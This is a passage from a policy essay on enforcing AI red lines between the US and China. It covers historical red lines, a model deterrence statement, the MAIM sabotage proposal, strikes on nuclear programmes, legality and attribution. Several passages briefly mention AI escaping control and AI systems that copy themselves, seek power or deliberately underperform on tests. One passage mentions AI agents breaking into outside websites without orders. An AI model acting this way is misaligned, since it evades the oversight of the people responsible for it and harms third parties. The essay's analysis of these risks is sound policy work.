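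China and the United States had no diplomatic relations, so the warning reached Washington indirectly. American officials thought Panikkar was too sympathetic to Beijing. Truman suspected that Zhou wanted to influence a coming United Nations vote on Korea, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought Zhou was probably bluffing. American troops began crossing the parallel on 7 October. Chinese troops entered Korea later that month and by the end of the year had pushed the American-led forces out of the North.

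China's red line, the 38th parallel, was easy to recognise, and China had moved a large army to the Korean border over the summer, which should have made its threat more credible. But its public warning was vague, and the precise one came privately through someone Washington distrusted. The precise warning also came after Truman had approved the advance, so stopping would have meant reversing a decision. Some scholars therefore call it a compellent threat, though Sechser leaves it out of his data because American troops had not yet crossed. It is uncertain whether stopping at the parallel would have kept China out of the war, since some historians think Mao had other strong reasons to intervene.

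### Finding a way round the line

A rival that believes a threat may still look for something the threat doesn't cover. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argues that states often compete this way rather than by trying to look more willing to fight. They make a small gain by fait accompli, taking it without asking and leaving the other side to accept the loss or escalate. He found that two-thirds of such land seizures since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as a disputed stretch of border.

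In a later article, Altman counted 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 cases in which a publicly declared threat made a state hand over territory, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). But Dartmouth College's Dickey Center, describing Altman's book on conquest, notes that miscalculated seizures have started many wars since 1945.

*The Fait Accompli and Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller, 2020) cites Altman's definition of a red line as the part of a demand that separates compliance from violation. A line is weak if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or impossible to verify. A cap on training runs is precise but somewhat arbitrary, because nothing obvious happens just above it. A government might hesitate to start a crisis over a run that was 20% too large. If the rival then made each run 20% larger than the last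 one the government had tolerated, the thirteenth would be more than ten times the original limit. *Salami Tactics* (2021) examines similar repeated small gains in territorial expansion. A government can guard against such gains by measuring every run against the original limit.

Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, doubts that wording red lines better would help in cyberspace. Attackers keep finding new weaknesses, and he describes four very different uses of a single software flaw within seven months. He wants governments to find and close weaknesses instead of announcing more lines. His argument also applies to a list of forbidden AI algorithms, because researchers could easily get round it with a new method. It applies less to data centres, which take a long time to build and are hard to disguise.

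In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman warns that a clear policy is "no panacea" and suggests that tripwires often work better. American troops in West Berlin were one such tripwire. They were too few to stop a Soviet attack, but the Soviet Union couldn't take the city without fighting them. Resident inspectors in a data centre could serve a similar purpose. To start a forbidden run, the rival would have to deceive or expel them, and expelling them would be hard to pass off as a misunderstanding.

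### Syria's chemical weapons, 2012–2018

On 20 August 2012 President Barack Obama said it would be a red line for the United States if "a whole bunch" of Syria's chemical weapons were moved or used. He said this would change his calculations but did not name a response. Reports of small attacks followed over the next few months. In June 2013 his administration concluded that President Bashar al-Assad's government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale, and promised more support for the rebels fighting him.

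On 21 August 2013 a much larger sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus. The US government put the death toll at 1,429, though other estimates were lower. Obama decided on military strikes, but after the British Parliament voted against taking part, he asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. In Fearon's theory, voters punish a leader who makes a threat and backs down. But polls showed that more Americans opposed the strikes than supported them, so Obama's public commitment put little pressure on him to act.

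Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. The United States and Russia agreed on the terms on 14 September, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. By June 2014 it had shipped out the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. The threat of force failed to deter the Ghouta attack but helped compel Syria to surrender most of its stockpile. The deal also included an assurance, since the United States held back its strikes while Syria complied.

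Syria's declaration turned out to be incomplete. The deal also left Syria with chlorine, which has many civilian uses. Syria didn't have to declare it, but the convention bans its use as a weapon. Investigators found that government forces dropped chlorine on several towns in 2014 and 2015, and the United States didn't respond with force.

On 4 April 2017, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. Three days later, President Trump ordered the launch of 59 cruise missiles at the air base that American officials said the attacking aircraft had used. A year later, dozens of people died in a chlorine attack in Douma, and the United States, Britain and France struck three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. Syria and Russia denied that the Syrian government was responsible for either chemical attack.

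The 2017 strike didn't end the chemical attacks. Reports of them became much rarer after the larger strikes of April 2018, but by then Assad had almost won the war around Damascus and had less use for the weapons, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the strikes.

Obama's red line had all but one of the weaknesses Altman identifies. "A whole bunch" of chemical weapons was an imprecise threshold, small attacks were hard to verify, and the later deal was incomplete because it let Syria keep its chlorine. The exception was arbitrariness, since the line relied on a ban on chemical weapons that most countries had already accepted.

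### What could an AI red line name?

A useful red line on AI would name something that the rival can recognise before it acts, that outsiders can observe, and that happens early enough for a response to matter. Each obvious candidate falls short on at least one of these criteria.

| Line | Can the rival recognise it? | Can outsiders observe it? | Does it come early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run above a set size | Yes, its developers can calculate the size in advance | Only with access to records | Yes at first, but less so as algorithms improve |
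| Automated AI research | Not without a detailed definition | Only with access to records and staff | No, if the line is research without any humans |
| An undeclared data centre | Yes, once there is a duty to declare | Often, if it is large | Yes, if someone notices it during construction |
| Refusal of an inspection | Yes | Yes, at once | Only if inspectors know where to look |

Automated AI research is closest to what people fear and the hardest to draw a line around. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in November 2026 that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A line at any use of AI in AI research would come too late, because companies in both countries already use AI to help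 build their next models. A line at research with no humans involved might leave no time to respond. A line in between, such as an AI system starting a large training run without a person's approval, would be more practical, but outsiders would need the company's logs to detect it.

Undeclared data centres and refused inspections are much easier to observe than a training run that exceeds a size limit, but a rival that has rejected an agreement has no duty to declare its sites or admit inspectors. A government would first have to persuade it to accept those duties. A limit on training size doesn't require them, so it is the best starting point with a rival that refuses an agreement. The government could then treat a refused inspection as evidence that the rival has exceeded the limit.

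### The public calls of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges governments to agree on red lines for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. It now has more than 300 signatories, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and senior Chinese scientists. The campaign uses "red line" to mean an international ban, which is broader than a threat by one government.

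The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, an earlier statement by scientists did, calling for bans on AI systems that copy themselves, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own or deliberately do badly in tests. Transformer expected the new campaign to have little effect on policy, mainly because of American opposition. Less than a month remains before the deadline, and governments have not reached the agreement the campaign asks for.

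One of the campaign's examples is a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". A company may learn that a system can do this only after training it, when it has already crossed the line. A government could also authorise rapid self-improvement and claim that it had not crossed the line. The organisers suggest that national regulators could enforce the rules while an international body checked compliance. That is a sensible structure for a treaty, but it doesn't specify what would happen to a great power that broke the rules.

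On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to "draw a line in the sand" by agreeing that humans must always keep control of AI (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He set out four aims: control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and hopes to reach an agreement at the summit that November, though Burnham acknowledged that the world can't wait that long.

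Burnham's principle could help start negotiations, but it isn't yet a red line in the sense used here. It has no measurable threshold or penalty, and almost every developer would claim to comply with it. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami, and those could be more specific.

### A model statement

A government could try to deter a specific act by sending its rival a message like the one below. It is written for Washington to send, but Beijing could use almost the same text and offer rare-earth licences instead of rented compute.

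> As long as no developer in your country trains an AI model with more than 10^27 FLOP, we will hold our own developers to the same limit and license your companies to rent compute. If we have evidence of a larger run, our named official will privately tell yours the location and the reasons for our concern. You will then have ten days to show inspectors the site and its records. Your inspectors may visit our sites on the same terms. If inspectors find a run above the limit at your site, or you refuse the inspection, we will suspend the licences the next day and allow our own developers one run of the size we suspect. We will restore the licences and cancel any unfinished run of our own within 14 days after inspectors confirm that your run has stopped and that nobody is using the resulting model. We will impose no further penalty for that run.

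The limit of 10^27 FLOP is a placeholder. The two governments should choose a figure slightly above the largest run either country has completed, so that neither has to stop anything when the statement takes effect. They would also have to lower the limit as algorithms improved.

The ten-day deadline would be short enough for most large sites. A data centre with 200,000 H100s running at half speed would need about 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. A site with a million H100s would need only 23 days, so the government should demand a faster answer there. The response is also mild enough that a government could use it against a run only slightly above the limit. A harsher threat, such as the sabotage proposed under MAIM, would make a mistaken accusation much more dangerous.

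The United States would have to start by licensing some of the compute it restricted in November, because it can't threaten to withdraw something it is already withholding. Those licences would also assure Beijing that it would gain something by complying. Both governments would find the inspections hardest to accept, though they might be easier to arrange with inspectors from a country both sides trusted.

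Each part of the statement prevents a different failure:

| Missing part | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The rival advances a little at a time until someone objects, and can say it didn't know where the line was |
| Rule about evidence | The rival denies everything, and the accuser must reveal its sources or act without convincing anyone |
| Response | The rival knows that the government disapproves, but not that crossing the line will cost it anything |
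| Private channel | The rival has to give in publicly, or the warning comes through someone it distrusts, as in 1950 |
| Way back | The rival expects the penalty to continue even if it stops, as Iraq did in the 1990s, so it has little reason to stop |

Only accusations need to stay private at first, and the US–China incident channel could carry them if both governments agreed on who would answer. They should test the channel with a harmless inquiry before a crisis, to check that someone senior reads the messages. The government drawing the red line should publish it, so that breaking its promise to enforce it would be embarrassing.

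### Should the line be clear or vague?

A clear line also tells the rival how far it can safely go, so some governments leave their lines vague on purpose. The United States has usually avoided saying whether it would fight to defend Taiwan, partly to discourage a Chinese attack without encouraging Taiwan to declare independence. A leader can also back down from a vague threat without embarrassment, which makes the threat less believable.

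Whether a vague limit works depends on how much the rival fears the response. Suppose a rival wants the largest training run it can get, up to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. It gains 1 unit of benefit from each 10^27 FLOP and would lose P units from the response. If the limit is clearly set at 10^27 FLOP, exceeding it gains the rival at most 0.5 units, so the rival complies if P is above 0.5.

Now suppose the rival knows only that the line is somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 × 10^27, with every point equally likely. Its expected payoff from a run of size x, measured in units of 10^27, is

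x − P × (x − 0.5)

If P is above 1, each increase in size adds more risk than benefit, so the rival stops at 0.5. If P is below 1, it goes to 1.5. A vague line therefore restrains a very frightened rival more than a clear one would. But when P is between 0.5 and 1, a clear line would stop the rival at 10^27 and a vague one wouldn't restrain it.

A government that believes AI will decide the balance of power probably isn't easy to frighten, which is a reason to draw a clear line. The two governments could also interpret a vague line differently. Beijing might sincerely think a training run was allowed, and then treat Washington's response as an unprovoked attack on its industry.

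A clear red line can still fail because, as Altman and Powers (2022) point out in *When Redlines Fail*, an adversary can simply ignore it. Three weeks after they wrote this, Russia invaded Ukraine despite explicit American threats of severe sanctions. They don't think governments should give up red lines altogether. A government should draw one only where it would rather carry out the threatened response than let a breach pass, and it should check this with its legislature and allies before announcing it.

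The government can still be vague about what happens if the rival keeps going. In the model statement, it guarantees a minimum response and promises no further penalty if the rival stops, but it doesn't specify the response to a second or third forbidden run. The rival would know exactly where the line is and what would happen at first if it crossed it, but couldn't work out in advance whether it could withstand the penalties for continuing.

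## Would sabotage or military strikes stop a rival's AI programme?

If sanctions and warnings fail, a government could try to damage the rival's AI programme itself. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, wrote in TIME that countries enforcing a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence proposal mentioned earlier, around threats of this kind. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

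### What MAIM claims

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. If a rival were about to build superintelligence, a state would expect the rival to dominate it or the AI to escape control and endanger everyone, so it would have a reason to act before the project finished. They also recommend MAIM as a policy because they think governments can make this standoff safer by agreeing on how it should work.

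One proposed escalation ladder runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with small steps gives the target a chance to back down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a standoff based on these threats is stable only if each state can see what its rival is doing and disrupt it. Governments would also have to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a chatbot, build data centres away from cities, and avoid protecting them so heavily that only missiles could disable them.

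MAIM probably doesn't yet describe how governments behave. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, beyond export controls. Sabotage might stay hidden, but threats can't deter anyone if they are secret.

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates how likely MAIM is to work if China tries to stop the United States. According to Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, there is about a 70% chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is

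0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

Raising each estimate by ten points would bring the result to 39%, and lowering each by ten points would bring it to 15%. The estimates are personal judgments, and they depend on each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

### Could a government recognise the danger in time?

Satellites and sales records can reveal a lot about a rival's chips but little about its algorithms. Arnold cites DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. He also imagines a false alarm, in which Washington sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and concludes that it is racing to superintelligence. More spying would help, but the rival can't easily tell whether a spy wants to monitor its progress or steal its work.

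Governments would also struggle to decide when to act. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement, but waiting until then could leave no time to respond. MIRI says an earlier line wouldn't fully solve the problem, because developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do and can improve it a great deal after the main training run.

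Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that vague red lines can deter. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, whereas two governments could look at the same AI company and disagree about whether its research was automated.

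Hendrycks and Khoja add that early sabotage can itself show a rival what other states won't tolerate. They also say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, meaning proof of who was responsible. Both claims can be true, but not of the same attack, because an anonymous attack can delay a project without revealing which government objects or what would satisfy it.

Inspections would reduce the uncertainty, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to obtain them by threatening sabotage. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten something else instead, but the rival would see that as blackmail.

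### How much delay would an attack gain?

A developer can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and copies of finished models can survive the loss of a data centre. Destroying hardware sets a programme back further. If the rival rebuilds at its usual pace, the earlier formula for compute lost to export controls gives a rough estimate of the delay. If the rival's compute doubles every year, destroying 11% of it would delay the programme by two months, destroying half by a year, and destroying 90% by about three years and four months. If compute doubles every six months, each delay is half as long.

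Destroying enough of a rival's AI infrastructure to stop its programme would be extremely difficult. Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither rival could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. A rival could also spread its training across more sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's largest data centres are too big and produce too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting them would take money and time from research.

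Protecting AI projects also makes the remaining ways of stopping them more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes. MAIM therefore relies on states leaving their most valuable projects exposed, even though it gives them a strong reason to protect those projects.

The threat may not deter even if the attack would probably work. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND researchers' objection that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives it up or a rival wrecks it. Suppose winning the race is worth 10, and an attack that stops the programme costs its owner an extra 1 in ruined equipment. The owner will race unless it thinks the chance of such an attack is at least b, where

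10 × (1 − b) = 1 × b

This makes b about 91%. If the attacker threatened enough further harm to bring the total to 10, a 50% chance would be enough. The numbers are invented, but they show why a government that wasn't sure it could destroy the programme might threaten other parts of the rival's country.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is useful even if the rival keeps racing, because it could steer the rival away from the riskiest kinds of research. War games suggest that it would also slow the rival down. MIRI reports that players in two such exercises often sabotaged each other's projects, and that both sides carried on more slowly. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 43 games of the exercise *Intelligence Rising*, reports that disrupting chip supplies slowed AI but didn't stop it.

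### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. States have attacked nuclear programmes several times, with mixed results.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and that French staff and international inspectors would have made diversion difficult. She found that Iraq had no fully organised weapons programme before the attack. Afterwards Saddam Hussein ordered a secret one, which grew from a few hundred staff to several thousand and was close to success when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with the reactor, but defenders of the raid argue that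 Iraq had to start again with a slower method and still had no bomb ten years later.

Israel also destroyed a reactor in Syria in September 2007, before it began operating. Syria cleared the site, and there is no public evidence that it built another. Syria had concealed the project and depended heavily on North Korean help, so it was much less able than Iraq to start again.

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. MIRI cites an estimate that it affected about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the affected centrifuges, and its stock of enriched uranium continued to grow. The software also spread to computers in other countries.

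Israel began a much larger attack on Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. President Trump said the sites were "obliterated". In a leaked early assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. The CIA's director said several key facilities would take years to rebuild, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. The IAEA's Rafael Grossi thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months. These estimates differ partly because starting a few centrifuges takes far less time than rebuilding a nuclear industry.

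The strikes on Iran destroyed equipment at known locations, but the attackers lost track of uranium they had previously been able to count. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within days of the ceasefire, and the agency still can't verify uranium that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

| Attack | Delay gained | Target's later effort | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|---|
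| Iraq, 1981 | Disputed | Much larger, and secret | Continued at declared sites, but missed the secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Apparently permanent | No known revival | One visit in 2008, then refusal |
| Stuxnet | Probably months at most | Iran added more centrifuges | Continued |
| Iran, June 2025 | Estimates from months to years | Uncertain without inspections | Mostly lost |

Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined attacks on nuclear facilities since the Second World War in *Attacking the Atom* (2011). They found that some attacks delayed the target's programme, but that later attackers could not count on the same conditions. There are few cases, and several happened during wars in which the attacker was also bombing many other targets. States also choose their targets, so the record leaves out sites they thought too dangerous or too difficult to attack.

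### Attacking a nuclear-armed great power

None of these targets had nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy raised the subject in Moscow, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers rejected an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. By August 1969, China had a small arsenal and had fought Soviet forces on the border. That month a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites.

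Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack on a country's territory. Ukraine, which was already fighting off an invasion, has struck air bases deep inside Russia, and India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other in May 2025 but stopped after four days. But a campaign large enough to destroy most of a great power's compute would be far harder to keep limited.

AI programmes are in some ways easier to attack than nuclear programmes, because a large AI data centre is easier to find than a small enrichment plant and the chip supply chain has few suppliers. But many more civilians use data centres, so an attack on one could disrupt hospitals and payments as well as AI research. The victim might reasonably see it as an attack on the whole country.

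A state's willingness to take these risks depends on what it thinks superintelligence can do. Hendrycks and Khoja believe superintelligence could let its owner defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. James Fearon disagrees in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a defender could use decoys, move its weapons around and keep their controls off computer networks, while the attacker could never properly test a plan to destroy them all at once. If Fearon is right, a state that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion, so it would have much less reason to start a war. But in the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that a war could start because of what leaders believe about AI, even if they are wrong.

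### Would a losing state strike first?

In many of the *Intelligence Rising* games, the losing side turned to military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the organisers became much more worried about war after running the games. Players risk nothing by starting a war, so the games can't show how often real governments would start one.

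Fear of being attacked can also lead a state to attack first. Arnold describes two states that each expect the other to strike them if they get close to superintelligence, so each wants to strike first. Suppose a government would suffer 40 units of harm if it attacked first, 100 if it was attacked first, and none if neither side attacked. It should wait only if it thinks the chance of the rival attacking is below 40%. If backups and spare data centres reduced the harm from being attacked to 60, that threshold would rise to 67%.

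Some proposals would make AI programmes harder to destroy. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while protecting and spreading out their own. India and Pakistan made a similar agreement about their nuclear installations in 1988, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience and explicitly don't try to restrict the pace of AI progress.

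Mazarr thinks AI progress will be gradual and uneven enough to keep leaders calm. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a sudden leap once AI systems take over AI research, and think heavily protected projects would cause panic. Recent advances towards self-improving AI make it riskier to assume progress will be gradual. But faster progress leaves less time to confirm a threat before attacking.

Resilience would make war less likely, but it wouldn't enforce a slowdown. A government that protected its data centres and promised not to attack its rival's would need another way to stop the rival from racing, such as the penalties short of force described earlier.

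### When would force be lawful?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other. The Security Council can authorise force unless a permanent member vetoes it. Article 51 also preserves a state's right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs.

Many lawyers accept that a state may act just before an attack that is clearly about to happen. They often cite the American diplomat Daniel Webster, who wrote in the 1840s that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Mueller distinguishes these pre-emptive attacks, which may be legal, from preventive attacks, which aim to stop a danger that may arise later and are usually illegal. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack on Osirak.

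Most MAIM attacks would be preventive. A company training a model in its own country has not attacked anyone, and current international law gives other states no right to bomb it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, and that norms will change as governments understand the danger. But a rule allowing such strikes would apply to both sides. Since American companies lead in AI, it could justify a Chinese strike on the United States sooner than an American strike on China.

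MAIM's threats would be legally doubtful too. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised in 1996 that a threat to use force is unlawful if the force itself would be. It is less clear when a cyberattack counts as force. Many governments and lawyers would say it does if its effects resembled those of a physical attack, but they disagree about an attack that only deletes data. A state may respond to another's unlawful act with countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal, provided they are proportionate and don't involve force.

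An agreement could strengthen the legal basis for such action if its members consented in advance to specific measures, such as letting another party shut down a forbidden data centre remotely. That consent would not authorise action against a state that refused to join, and a member might withdraw it as soon as another state tried to act on it.

### Who carried out the attack?

A state can also retaliate against the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel. In 2018, attackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea and left clues that pointed to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the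 attack.

An intrusion could also be the work of an AI agent acting without orders, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into outside websites. The victim might trace such an intrusion to a Chinese company's computers and wrongly conclude that Beijing had ordered it.

Suppose investigators initially think there is a 40% chance that a government ordered an intrusion, a 40% chance that an AI agent acted alone, and a 20% chance that a third party wanted to blame someone else. They then find a clear trail to a company in the suspected country. If a government would leave such a trail 60% of the time, a stray agent 90% and a third party 30%, the chance that the government ordered the attack is

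(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 36%

The trail makes it slightly less likely that the suspected government was responsible, because a government would more often hide its tracks. How it responds to a request for logs would be more informative. If a guilty government would hand over convincing logs 20% of the time and an innocent one 70%, cooperation lowers the chance that it was responsible to about 14%, while a refusal raises it to about 60%. These percentages are invented too, but a country that retaliated after a similar refusal would still have a large chance of punishing an innocent one.

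A guilty government could blame a rogue AI agent, so each side would have some reason to doubt the other's explanation even when it was true. Companies could make such explanations easier to check by keeping tamper-resistant records of what their agents did and who instructed them.

Under international law, a state is responsible for a company's actions if it directed or controlled them. It also must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. China might therefore have to stop a Chinese company's agent once it knew about the intrusion, but the intrusion alone wouldn't entitle the United States to retaliate with force. The accuser also has to prove its case. In 2003 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile that hit a tanker in 1987, so it couldn't claim self-defence for destroying Iranian oil platforms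 in response.

### From a disputed intrusion to war

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent at a Chinese company breaks into an American data centre and ruins a large training run. Nobody ordered the attack, and the Chinese government doesn't know about it.

| Step | Where Washington could stop | Where Beijing could stop |
|---|---|---|
| American investigators trace the intrusion to the company | Ask about it privately through the incident channel | Halt the company's agents and save the logs |
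| Beijing denies everything, and Washington publicly accuses it | Withdraw the deadline and accept a joint inquiry | Admit that it doesn't yet know what happened |
| The United States secretly disables a Chinese data centre, which also cuts off a hospital | Choose a trade penalty instead, or restore the site at once | Demand compensation without retaliating |
| China disables several American data centres and puts its missile forces on alert | Treat the exchange as over and propose a three-day halt | Respond in kind but leave its missiles off alert |
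| Washington takes the alert for preparation to attack, and bombs data centres in China | Check by hotline first, and strengthen its defences | Announce a pause before responding |
| China fires missiles at American bases | Accept a ceasefire | Limit the response and say that it is finished |

The escalation is easiest to stop in the first two steps, when nobody has died and both governments can still call the intrusion an accident. After the hospital loses its computers, Chinese leaders would face public anger over a real attack, while American leaders would still think they were responding to an attack by China.

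Secrecy can make it easier to stop escalation, because leaders who haven't publicly accused each other can choose not to retaliate. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones during the Korean War. The US government knew but kept quiet, partly to avoid public pressure for a wider war. A secret attack on a data centre might also stay contained, unless too many people noticed the damage.

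Governments have also stopped after open retaliation. On 23 June 2025, the day after the American strikes, Iran fired missiles at a US air base in Qatar. It gave warning, and nobody died. President Trump publicly thanked Iran for the notice and announced a ceasefire within hours. Iran limited its retaliation and then stopped partly because it was much weaker than the United States and had little to gain from a longer war. Two great powers that each believed the other was about to win the AI race would find it harder to stop after a limited retaliation.
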